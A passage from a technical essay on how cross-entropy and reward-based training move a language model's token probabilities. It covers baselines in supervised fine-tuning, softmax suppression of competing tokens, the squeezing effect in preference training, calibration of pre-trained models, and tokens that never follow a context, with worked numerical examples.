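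That requires the competitors' rewards to differ. Suppose A gets a reward of 1 while B and C stay at zero. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.6, and the pushes on the logits become +0.84 for X, −0.36 for A, −0.40 for B and −0.08 for C. The push against A has weakened, as intended, but B is now pushed down more than A, and more than before, although its reward has not changed.

Comparing reward differences also shows how similar two schemes that sound like opposites can be. Wu and colleagues tried one setting that gives +0.1 to competitors among the model's hundred most likely tokens and 0 to the rest, and another that gives 0 to the likely competitors and −0.1 to the rest. The first appears to reward plausible alternatives and the second to penalize implausible ones. But subtracting 0.1 from every reward in the first setting, which leaves the expected update unchanged, gives its competitors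 exactly the rewards they have in the second. The settings then differ only in the target's reward, which is 0.1 higher in the second. In expectation, the two updates therefore differ by the cross-entropy step times $0.1\,\pi(x)$, which is at most a tenth of that step, and the second setting pushes slightly harder towards the target.

### Minus infinity and a target probability of zero

The minus infinity that Tan and colleagues assign to outputs outside the data is also compatible with the zero, because their reward passes through an exponential before it affects training. In their general formula, the auxiliary distribution that supplies the training samples is

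$$q(y) \propto \exp\left( \frac{\alpha \log \pi(y) + R(y)}{\alpha + \beta} \right),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how closely $q$ follows the current model and $\beta$ how spread out it is. Maximum likelihood corresponds to $\beta = 1$ with $\alpha$ approaching zero, which leaves $q(y) \propto e^{R(y)}$. The reward is then the logarithm of a target probability, up to a constant, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

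The zero point is arbitrary on this scale too, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. But the differences between rewards mean something else here. If Tan and colleagues gave competitors a reward of 0 and the target a reward of 1, then in a four-token vocabulary the target would get 48% of the training samples and each competitor 17%. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the target would get about 0.005%, and the model would learn close to nothing from the text. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore gives competitors a reward of zero in the policy-gradient account but minus infinity on this scale.

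Xie and colleagues do without rewards and ask which distribution a loss drives the model to match. When the loss is cross-entropy towards some target distribution $Q$, its gradient for the logit of token $k$ is $\pi(k) - Q(k)$. One can run this backwards. Given any differentiable loss on the next token, compute its gradient $g_k$ for each logit and read off

$$Q(k) = \pi(k) - g_k.$$

For the standard loss in the example, $g$ is −0.90, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. These are the pushes in the table with their signs reversed, because training moves down the loss. Subtracting them from the probabilities gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. The zeros here are target probabilities, so the loss trains the model to give the competitors no probability. DFT multiplies the gradient by 0.10, and the same subtraction then gives 0.19 for X and 0.54, 0.225 and 0.045 for the others. DFT's target is therefore modestly higher for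 X and keeps the alternatives in their present proportions to one another.

A clear advantage of this account is that the target distribution of standard cross-entropy stays at 1, 0, 0, 0 throughout, whereas the reward description needs a new reward function at every step. (DFT's target does move with the model.) The account also makes it easy to see that the loss treats the alternatives alike. Xie and colleagues' method changes this by using a second, instruction-tuned model to spread the remaining target probability. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model trained on 67,000 worked solutions, averaged 38.1 on five benchmarks, against 32.9 with probability weighting alone. Part of that gain may simply come from information in the second model.

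Xie and colleagues consider the target distribution more fundamental than the loss, but the target still depends on how the loss is scaled. If we double the loss and halve the learning rate, plain gradient descent takes exactly the same steps, but the rule now gives 1.90, −0.60, −0.25 and −0.05, which are not probabilities. A uniform penalty of $c = -1$ causes the same problem to a lesser degree, giving 1.09 for X and slightly negative values for the rest. For the weighted cross-entropy loss, the rule gives a proper distribution only when the weight is between 0 and 1, the range to which Xie and colleagues restrict their result.

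So a competing token may have a reward of 0, an advantage of −1, a log-scale reward of minus infinity or a target probability of 0, all for the same update. Claims that depend on the sign or size of one of these numbers, such as "cross-entropy gives no negative feedback" or "the model earns ten points for X", do not hold in every account. The gap of 10 between X and its competitors is the same under any baseline, but it disappears when one treats the demonstrations as the samples instead of the model's own draws. The competitors are tied in every account, because no single training example contains a reason to prefer "superb" to "seventeen". The pushes on the logits are also the same, since every account has to reproduce them.

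### Whether supervised training lacks a baseline

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* nevertheless treats the zero baseline in its account of SFT as a defect, the "missing baseline problem". It argues that omitting the baseline adds avoidable noise to training and makes SFT spend as much effort on problems the model has mastered as on unsolved ones. In its proposed remedy, the model attempts each training problem twice, a checker records the fraction $\hat p$ of correct answers, and the training software multiplies the SFT loss on the demonstration by $1 - \hat p$.

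A baseline reduces the variance that comes from sampling actions. Supervised training has no such variance, because it computes the whole sum over tokens instead of drawing one, so the complaint about noise does not apply to it. If an algorithm did estimate the update in the four-token example from a single drawn token, the variance summed over the four logits would be 11.1 with a baseline of 0, 9.2 with a baseline of 1, and 8.4 with the best constant baseline, which is 2.19 by a formula that Han and Hu give. The choice of examples in each batch still adds noise to supervised training, but a baseline cannot reduce it, because subtracting a constant within a context leaves that context's exact gradient unchanged.

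$\hat p$ is also not a baseline in the sense of the proof. The proof averages over outputs drawn from the model, but the samples here are demonstrations, over which $\nabla \log \pi$ does not average to zero. Subtracting $\hat p$ from a reward of 1 therefore multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - \hat p$, which shrinks it more for some problems than for others. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a baseline is "not a reward-shaping term" and should not change what the agent is optimising, but this weight does. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* partly concedes the point by describing its formula as a surrogate gradient and "not an algebraic identity".

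The paper also proves that its method's updates have a smaller mean squared size than those of SFT. This follows from multiplying by weights between 0 and 1, and halving the loss would have the same effect. Estimating the weight adds noise that SFT doesn't have. For example, with two attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

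The paper's complaint about wasted effort has more merit, though it isn't quite right as stated. SFT does put the same coefficient in front of $\nabla \log \pi$ for every demonstration, but the gradient shrinks as the model learns. When a target token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its logit is only 0.01. If mastering a problem meant being able to reproduce the demonstration, SFT's updates would shrink without any extra weighting. But a model may reliably solve a problem in its own way and still assign low probability to the demonstrator's wording, in which case SFT keeps training it towards that wording. The weight $1 - \hat p$ reduces this effect.

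Weighting seems to have helped in the experiments, which trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.0% with weighted SFT and 76.4% with ordinary SFT. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT lowered the score from 56.4% to 52.2%, while weighted SFT raised it to 57.4%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 24.2% with both methods.

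A control with random weights of the same average size tests whether smaller steps alone explain the gains. On the smallest model, with four attempts per problem, random weights gave 21.4% on MATH-500 and success-based weights gave 24.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, random weights gave 15.2% and success-based weights gave 20.7%. Both GPQA-Diamond scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so that gap may have more to do with answering in the required format than with knowing the science.

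## How the softmax lowers competing tokens

Training changes the logits in the same way whichever account of the reward one prefers. But each token's probability depends on all the logits, so the change in its own logit doesn't determine whether its probability rises or falls. Wu and colleagues conclude that a rising target probability forces the competitors' probabilities down. This must be true of their combined probability, but individual competitors can still become more likely, depending on how training changes the logits.

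### Raising only the target's logit

Suppose a step raises the target's logit by $\delta$ and leaves every other logit alone. The exponentials of the competitors stay as they were, while the sum in the denominator grows. Every competitor's probability therefore shrinks by the same factor,

$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi(x)\,(e^{\delta} - 1)}.$$

In the four-token example, raising X's logit by 0.81 increases its exponential from 1 to 2.25 and the sum of exponentials from 10 to 11.25. X's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and each competitor keeps 89% of its probability, so A drops to 0.533, B to 0.222 and C to 0.044. A is still 2.4 times as likely as B and 12 times as likely as C.

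Here Wu and colleagues' statement holds for each competitor separately, and normalisation alone lowers the competitors' probabilities. The distribution that Gu and colleagues train towards has this form. A gradient step on the cross-entropy loss differs because it also changes the competitors' logits.

### A gradient step on free logits

The simplest model of such a step treats each logit as a parameter of its own, which training can move without disturbing the others. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent changes the logits by $\eta$ times the pushes given earlier:

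$$\Delta z_x = \eta\,(1 - \pi(x)), \qquad \Delta z_a = -\eta\,\pi(a) \quad \text{for a competitor } a.$$

A step of size 0.1 does the following to the example:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (target) | +0.090 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| A | −0.060 | 0.600 | 0.584 |
| B | −0.025 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| C | −0.005 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

Because X gains probability, the competitors' total falls from 0.900 to 0.887. But A alone loses 0.016, which is more than X gains, and the difference goes to B and C. Both become slightly more likely, even though their logits fell and the training text supported neither.

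The reason is that a probability depends on how a logit moves relative to the rest. For small changes,

$$\Delta \log \pi(a) \approx \Delta z_a - \sum_b \pi(b)\, \Delta z_b,$$

so a token gains probability if its logit rises by more, or falls by less, than the average logit, where the average weights each token by its probability. Write $S = \sum_b \pi(b)^2$ for the sum of squared probabilities. Substituting the gradient step gives an average change of $\eta\,(\pi(x) - S)$, and for a competitor

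$$\Delta \log \pi(a) \approx -\eta\,\big[\pi(a) + \pi(x) - S\big].$$

To first order, then, a competitor's probability falls only if

$$\pi(a) + \pi(x) > S.$$

$S$ is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. It is small when the distribution is flat and close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. In the example, $S$ is 0.435. A's probability plus the target's is 0.70, which is more than $S$, so A's probability falls. The sums for B and C are 0.35 and 0.15, both less than $S$, so their probabilities rise. The probability-weighted average of the logit changes is −0.034. A's logit falls by more than this, and those of B and C fall by less.

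$S$ is also the average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If the target is the most probable token, $\pi(x)$ is therefore at least $S$, and every competitor loses probability. If a competitor is the most probable token, it loses probability, and the others can go either way. For example, if the model gives a wrong token 0.9 and the target 0.001, $S$ is at least 0.81. Every other competitor has less than 0.1, so they all gain probability from the 0.9 token, even though they may be just as wrong.

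In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 competition-style problems, one position at a time, and checked where the model ranked the true next token. It came first at 83.8% of positions and was among the top eight at 97.5%. On such text, a step on free logits would lower every competitor's probability at about five positions in six. The remaining sixth includes the positions with the largest losses, and some competitors may gain probability there.

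#### Larger steps and repeated steps

The condition describes small steps. For steps of any size, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the exact ratio of new to old probability. For a competitor $a$ it is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi(a)} = \frac{1}{\sum_b \pi(b)\, e^{\eta\,[\,\pi(a) - \pi(b) + \mathbb{1}(b = x)\,]}}.$$

At a step size of 0.1, this gives a factor of 1.0075 for B, an increase of 0.75%. At a step size of 1, B falls to 0.238 and only C still rises. At 2.5, all three competitors fall. The denominator is a convex function of $\eta$ that equals 1 at $\eta = 0$. A competitor that satisfies the condition therefore falls at every step size, while one that fails it rises only at step sizes below some threshold.

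This may explain why Ren and Sutherland saw no exceptions in their simulation. They trained a 50-class classifier on a single example and found that the step raised the target and lowered all the other classes, a pattern they call "quite consistent" across settings. Their effective step was probably large, because it is the learning rate of 0.5 multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector. The result is a trend in simulations, and their own formula gives the counterexample when applied to the four-token example.

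The gains are also temporary if the same example comes up again and again. With repeated steps of 0.1, B peaks at 0.253 after the third step and then declines. C peaks at 0.057 around the tenth, when X has reached 0.28. From then on all three competitors fall, although A, at 0.43, is still ahead of X. (Real training text seldom repeats a context with the same continuation every time, and the next section takes up that case.)

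Wang and colleagues overlook the difference between logits and probabilities. They study reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where rewarding a sampled token moves the logits exactly as above. They state as a proposition that the probability of every token not sampled "strictly decreases", but their proof shows only that the logits of those tokens decrease. B and C in the table are counterexamples to the proposition.

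They use the proposition to argue that rewarding one correct path gradually makes other correct paths less likely. This is partly right. A model that samples its own tokens mostly picks the ones it already gives high probability, and when the most likely token is rewarded, every other token loses probability. If the example's reward went to A instead of X, a step of 0.1 would make C lose about 2% of its probability and B about 4%. The argument fails when an unlikely token is rewarded, because other unlikely tokens can then gain probability too.

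### When tokens and contexts share parameters

In a real network no logit is free. The same parameters produce all the logits in all contexts, so a step on one prediction changes many others. Ren and Sutherland separate this into three factors. If training takes a step in context $s$, the log-probabilities in some other context $s'$ change, to first order, by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid s') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(s')\; \mathcal{K}(s', s)\; \mathcal{G}(s).$$

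The product is easiest to read from right to left. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. With the minus sign in front, it pushes the target token's logit up and the other logits down.

$\mathcal{K}$ is a square table with a row and a column for every token. It converts pushes on the logits in $s$ into movements of the logits in $s'$. Its entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is the dot product of the gradient of $a$'s logit in $s'$ and the gradient of $b$'s logit in $s$, both with respect to the model's parameters. The entry is large when the two logits depend on the same parameters in the same way, so that pushing one up also raises the other. It is zero when they depend on separate parameters.

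$\mathcal{A}$ handles the normalisation in $s'$. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops the same framework, describes it as a centring operator that subtracts the probability-weighted average from every entry. The condition for a competitor to fall used the same subtraction. Free logits are the special case in which $s'$ and $s$ are the same context and $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix. If only the last layer of a network trains, $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector, so the results for free logits still hold with a rescaled step.

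The off-diagonal entries matter once the earlier layers also train. Suppose X and C are near-synonyms, and a push on either one's logit moves the other's by half as much. The step of 0.1 then changes C's logit by $-0.005 + 0.045 = +0.040$ instead of −0.005, and C's probability rises from 0.050 to 0.054. With free logits, a competitor's logit never rises. If the coupling is strong enough, a competitor can gain probability even when the target is already the most probable token, so the guarantee for that case no longer holds.

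#### Handwritten fours and nines

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the second factor with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of a 4, as intended. It also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike and the network processes them similarly. The step changes almost nothing for an image of a 0.

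Training on an image of a 9 lowers the probability of the competing label "4", while training on images of 4s raises it again. Over many steps, these effects add up, so that for an image of a 4, the network assigns more probability to "9" than to most other wrong digits. Other pairs that look alike, such as 5 and 3 or 8 and 5, show the same pattern.

The digits have only ten labels, unlike next-token prediction, but contexts in text overlap in much the same way. A training set may contain "The film was excellent" in one place and "The movie was superb" in another. In the first context, "superb" is a competitor, so the training step lowers its logit. In the second it is the target, and because the two contexts are so alike, the training step raises its logit in both. The loss at a single position doesn't reward synonyms of the target, but training on similar contexts can still raise their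 logits through the network's shared parameters.

Whole responses work similarly. Each token of a response has its own context, the prompt plus the response so far, and $\mathcal{K}$ compares these contexts. A paraphrase of the training response shares its prompt and many of its words, so a step that raises the original's probability can also raise the paraphrase's. But the probabilities of all possible responses add to one, so raising the original's pushes the others down. Whether a given paraphrase gains or loses probability depends on which effect is larger.

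This account assumes that similarities between contexts stay fairly stable while the model trains. Ren checked this on the digit network. The overall size of $\mathcal{K}$ changed a great deal over a thousand passes through the data, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed about the same after the first thirty or so passes. The confusions between similar digits faded as the network converged.

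Using the decomposition to predict a large model's behaviour token by token is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, $\mathcal{K}$ has 2.5 billion entries for every pair of contexts. Ren and Sutherland therefore summarise $\mathcal{K}$ by its overall magnitude, which they interpret as similarity. The magnitude measures how strongly two contexts affect each other, but not in which direction. Ren's thesis describes pairs of training examples in which learning one lowers the model's confidence on the other. The framework's explanation of why a particular paraphrase became more likely therefore partly assumes that training on one wording raises the probability of similar wordings.

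### A separate sigmoid for each token

To see how much of the suppression comes from the softmax, it helps to remove it. A sigmoid turns one logit into one probability without looking at the others:

$$\sigma(z_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_a}}.$$

Applying the sigmoid to the example's logits gives 0.50 for X, 0.86 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.33 for C. These add up to 2.4, which is allowed because each number is a separate probability that the token would fit here.

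If the loss is minus the logarithm of the target's sigmoid, $-\log \sigma(z_x)$, its gradient involves only $z_x$. With free logits and a step size of 0.1, X rises from 0.500 to 0.512 and the other three tokens do not change. A reward of zero therefore leaves a competitor unchanged here, whereas under a softmax it is equivalent to a penalty, as seen in the advantages of −1.

With sigmoids, the loss needs an explicit term, $-\log(1 - \sigma(z_a))$, for each token that the designer wants to train as a negative. A gradient step changes that token's logit by $-\eta\,\sigma(z_a)$, so likely tokens are lowered more than unlikely ones, as with the softmax. But each token's probability now depends only on its own logit, not on how its logit's change compares with an average. Every token trained as a negative therefore becomes less likely, and lowering A doesn't affect B or any token left out of the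 loss.

That last statement assumes that the logits are free parameters. In a network with shared parameters, a loss with only positive terms would raise tokens similar to the target, and nothing would lower them again. The model could even bring the loss close to zero by giving every token a probability near 1 in every context, which would make it useless. The softmax prevents this because its probabilities sum to 1, so two tokens cannot both have a probability near 1. Cross-entropy over a softmax therefore needs no negative examples, but it treats every token that did not come next as a competitor.

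### Penalties and the squeezing effect

A designer who keeps the softmax can still penalize a token explicitly, by reversing the sign of the gradient. If $m$ is the penalized token, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_m = -\eta\,(1 - \pi(m)), \qquad \Delta z_a = +\eta\,\pi(a) \quad \text{for every other token } a.$$

Ren and Sutherland show that the probability $m$ loses often goes to the most likely token instead of spreading over the remaining tokens. When $m$ is already unlikely, most of the other tokens lose probability too, and the most likely token gains what they and $m$ lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

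The four-token example shows this even at a step size of 0.1. In the table, the first update lowers C's logit by 0.095 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The other two updates are full gradient steps, one against C and one against A.

| Token | Before | Only C's logit lowered | Gradient step against C | Gradient step against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| A | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.613 | 0.586 |
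| B | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.260 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.051 |

The gradient step against C lowers C's probability by about 0.006 and raises A's by 0.013. The rest of A's gain comes from X and B. A step of size 1 in the same direction would raise A's probability to 0.71.

The calculation that gave the condition for a competitor to fall also explains this, with the signs reversed. Under a penalty on $m$, another token changes by

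$$\Delta \log \pi(a) \approx \eta\,\big[\pi(a) + \pi(m) - S\big],$$

so it gains only if its probability plus that of the penalized token exceeds $S$. With C penalized, A passes this test at 0.65 against 0.435, while B at 0.30 and X at 0.15 fail it. With A penalized, the test becomes easy, since A's 0.60 alone exceeds $S$, and every other token gains.

Ren and Sutherland prove that when only a model's last layer is trained, the penalized token's probability falls and that of the most probable other token rises. They also observe, without proving it, that likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and that the squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the penalized token is less likely. For small steps, all these tendencies follow from the condition, because a concentrated distribution has a large $S$ and a small $\pi(m)$ makes the threshold harder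 to reach. When the distribution is perfectly flat, there is no squeezing and the lost probability spreads evenly over the other tokens.

Their simulation with 50 classes shows the contrast. The model initially gave high probability to classes 5 to 11, and the highest to class 11. Penalizing class 11 moved its probability to other high-probability classes, such as 6, 9 and 10, and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalizing class 42, which had a probability of roughly one in 100,000, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

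Rewarding an unlikely token and penalising one have roughly opposite effects on the shape of the distribution. The reward lowers the probability of the most likely token and may raise the probabilities of some unlikely alternatives, whereas the penalty raises the probability of the most likely token and lowers those of the unlikely alternatives.

#### What normalisation alone would do

Some later papers attribute squeezing to the softmax normalisation by itself. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, offer a proof along these lines. They lower the penalized token's logit, hold all the others fixed, and correctly find that every other probability gets divided by

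$$1 + \pi(m)\,(e^{-\delta} - 1),$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the reduction. They then conclude that nearly all the other tokens become less likely. But the expression is smaller than 1, and dividing by it makes them more likely, all by the same factor. The column of the table in which only C's logit moves shows this: A, B and X each gain about half a percent.

Squeezing depends on the other half of the gradient step, which raises each remaining logit in proportion to its probability. A's logit rises by 0.060, B's by 0.025 and X's by 0.010. Because A is large and rises most, it adds more to the denominator than B and X do. Ren's intuition is that the gradient follows the steepest route to a lower probability for $m$, and that besides lowering $m$'s own logit, the most effective way to reduce that probability is to raise the largest exponential in the sum.

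Wang and colleagues use the full gradient step, but again they judge its effect by the logits. They argue that penalizing an incorrect top token cannot help a rare but valid alternative recover, because the alternative's logit rises in proportion to its own tiny probability. In the example, the step against A raises C's logit by only 0.005, yet C's probability grows by 2% because A's logit falls. A token that started at one in 100,000 would also gain nearly 2%, which would leave it at about one in 100,000. Their practical worry is therefore reasonable, but the rare token does recover a little, which their proposition seems to rule out.

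#### Evidence from preference training

Squeezing also requires large penalties on unlikely tokens. When a model samples its own tokens, it rarely draws one with a probability of 0.001, so the penalty on that token is weighted by only a thousandth in the expected update. Training on a fixed data set doesn't scale down penalties this way. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowers that of the rejected one, and people or other models often wrote both. It can therefore penalize a response that is already very unlikely under the model being trained.

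Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models in this way on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response. Eventually all of them fell, including those of the preferred responses, which the training was supposed to raise. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the token the model ranked first at each position of the preferred response. The summed log-probability of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Squeezing predicts this rise, which may also help explain why heavily trained models sometimes repeat themselves, because the top-ranked token at each position becomes increasingly likely to be chosen.

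The simple version of the theory has trouble with DPO, however. If a reward for one token and an equal penalty on another apply in the same context, the parts of the two steps that move all the other logits cancel, leaving

$$\Delta z_{+} = \eta, \qquad \Delta z_{-} = -\eta,$$

and no change for anything else. The remaining tokens then keep their ratios, as they did when only the target's logit moved, and nothing gets squeezed. Ren acknowledges this and notes that it conflicts with what happens in DPO. Part of the answer is that two responses share a context only up to the first word where they differ. After that, the rewards and the penalties land in different contexts, and the cancellation depends on how strongly $\mathcal{K}$ links them. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the detailed analysis of this interaction to future work.

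An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence than the curves. If the trouble comes from penalizing unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on preferred responses alone, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly, as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning on twice as many responses changes other things too, so reduced squeezing may not account for all of the improvement.

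The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning on a model's own samples. Huo and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the answers a mathematics model gives when it always picks its most likely token. This average rose from −124.3 to −122.4 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, after training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against a group of others. The change is small, and rewarding the model's usual answers would produce it without any penalties. On the 2025 problems, their table gives identical values to seven decimal places for GRPO, for a second standard algorithm and for their proposed method for preventing squeezing, probably because of a copying mistake.

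## Where the suppression stops over a whole data set

A token that competes in one training example is often the target in another. One review may continue "The film was" with "excellent", a second with "superb" and a third with "dull". Training on each review raises the logit of its word and lowers the logits of the other two, so the long-run result depends on the average over every occurrence of the context.

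### The average reward of a token

Let $p(a)$ be the fraction of occurrences in which token $a$ comes next. The token earns $1/\pi(a)$ in those occurrences and zero in the rest, so its average reward is

$$\bar r(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Under the policy, this reward still averages 1, because $\pi(a)$ cancels and the frequencies add to one. The token's advantage is therefore $p(a)/\pi(a) - 1$. It is positive if the model gives the token too little probability, negative if it gives too much, and zero if $\pi(a) = p(a)$. Multiplying the advantage by $\pi(a)$ gives the average push on the token's logit, $p(a) - \pi(a)$.

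Suppose "excellent", "superb" and "dull" follow the context 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Next token | Frequency | Model's probability | Average reward | Advantage | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

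Training lowers the probabilities of "superb" and "dull" here because the model sets them too high. Once the probabilities of the three words reach 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each word has an average reward of 1, and the average step is zero.

Individual examples still move the logits then. An example where "dull" comes next pushes that word's logit up by 0.9, and an example where it doesn't pushes the logit down by 0.1. The second kind is nine times as common, so the pushes cancel.

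The average loss in this context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a) \log \pi(a) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

In the example, the loss of 0.887 consists of an entropy of 0.802 and a divergence of 0.085. The entropy is a property of the text, so training can reduce only the divergence.

The same argument works when $p$ is not a frequency. With any soft target $q$, the implied reward is $q(a)/\pi(a)$, as in the image generators described earlier, and the pushes stop at $\pi = q$. Label smoothing, for example, mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the one-hot target. If 10% of the target is spread over 50,000 tokens, each competitor has a target probability of at least two in a million. If training has pushed a competitor's probability down to one in a hundred million, its reward is at least 200, and training raises that probability again.

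A designer can also draw a single target token at random from $q$ for each example. Li and colleagues, who trained those image generators, point out that this has the same effect on average as training on $q$ directly, but with more noise. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches by training language models on either exact next-token probabilities or sampled completions, using prompts that ask for samples from mathematical distributions. Across 12 models, both approaches brought the outputs much closer to the requested distributions, including kinds of distribution absent from the training data.

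### How well pre-trained models match the frequencies

A loss is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper because the KL divergence is smallest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. This requires the inverse-probability weight. With the indicator reward alone, the best policy would put all its probability on "excellent". This matters for fine-tuning methods that remove the weight.

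Properness only determines where the loss is lowest, and training may not reach that point. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) notes that neural networks are prone to miscalibration even when trained with proper losses. Researchers also can't compare $\pi$ with $p$ in a long context that occurs only once, so they usually test calibration, which pools many contexts. A model is calibrated if, across all the positions where it gives a token a probability of 70%, that token comes next 70% of the time.

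Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model were 70% confident on a set of predictions but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on that set would reduce the loss. They assume that pre-training makes such easy improvements, and prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction from a matching family can lower its loss. The average reward on those predictions is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, which is below 1, so the average push is also downward.

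Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this on 45 public models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, using web text from August 2026. They left each model unchanged and fitted corrections that used only its predicted probabilities, not the context. On held-out texts, the corrections reduced the loss by less than 0.34% for every model. For the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, the probability of the top-ranked token differed from how often it actually came next by an average of between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. They acknowledge that small gains do not rule out calibration errors that a better correction would reduce.

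A model can be well calibrated and still make large errors in individual contexts. For example, a model that ignored the context and always predicted each token's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. The largest Delphi model, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of about 0.446 per byte of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate of the unavoidable part is 0.317, which leaves about 0.13 that a better model could remove. The best correction to the model's probabilities reduced the loss by only 0.0006. Unless the corrections missed much of the miscalibration, almost all of the remaining avoidable loss must come from contexts that the model fails to tell apart.

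Nakkiran and colleagues also tested calibration on whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. They argue that a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give, and that long reasoning makes this hard to predict.

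These frequencies describe text, which can be wrong. If 70% of the documents that pose a question give the same mistaken answer, a model that matches that frequency gives the answer a probability of 0.7. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the probability of generating an answer need not equal the probability that it is correct, because a system that is 70% sure of an answer gets the most questions right by always giving that answer.

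### Tokens that never follow a context

If a token never follows a context, its frequency is zero, so its average reward is also zero and its advantage is −1 at every probability. The only point of balance is $\pi(a) = 0$, which a softmax over finite logits cannot reach.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes what gradient descent does in this situation. It fixes the vector $h$ that represents each context and trains only the final layer, which computes each token's logit as the dot product of $h$ with a vector for that token. In the training text, "doctor", "lawyer" and "mother" might follow "She is excellent at her role as a", each with its own frequency, while "run" never does. The loss can approach its lower bound, the entropy of the data, if the final layer can satisfy two conditions in all contexts at once.

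The first condition, compatibility, concerns the tokens that do follow a context. Some setting of the weights must make the difference between any two of their logits equal to their log-odds,

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

For the film example, "excellent" must be 1.25 above "superb", and "superb" 0.69 above "dull".

The second condition, separability, requires a direction in weight space that, for each context, raises the logits of all seen tokens by the same amount and the logit of every unseen token by at least 1 less. Moving $\gamma$ times as far in this direction keeps the odds among the seen tokens unchanged and shrinks the probability of each unseen token at least in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$.

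Thrampoulidis proves that, when both conditions hold and the step size is small enough, the weights under gradient descent split into two parts. One part settles at finite values that give the seen tokens their correct log-odds. The other part grows without limit, and its direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between seen and unseen tokens for a given size of the weights. The loss approaches the entropy but never reaches it, and the logits of unseen tokens fall without limit relative to those of seen tokens.

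But an unseen token's probability falls slowly, because the push on it is proportional to its remaining probability. Suppose a fourth word starts with a probability of 0.1 after "The film was" and never appears there. With free logits and a step size of 0.1, its probability would be about 0.007 after a thousand occurrences of the context and 0.0007 after ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in training divides the probability by about ten and widens the logit gap by only 2.3.

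The theorem guarantees both conditions when the vectors $h$ are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Language models fall far short of this requirement, with thousands of dimensions and billions of contexts. The conditions can also hold without it, as in Thrampoulidis's own illustration, which has three contexts in two dimensions. A full network can also change the vectors $h$ during training, whereas in the analysis they are fixed.

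### Contexts that occur only once

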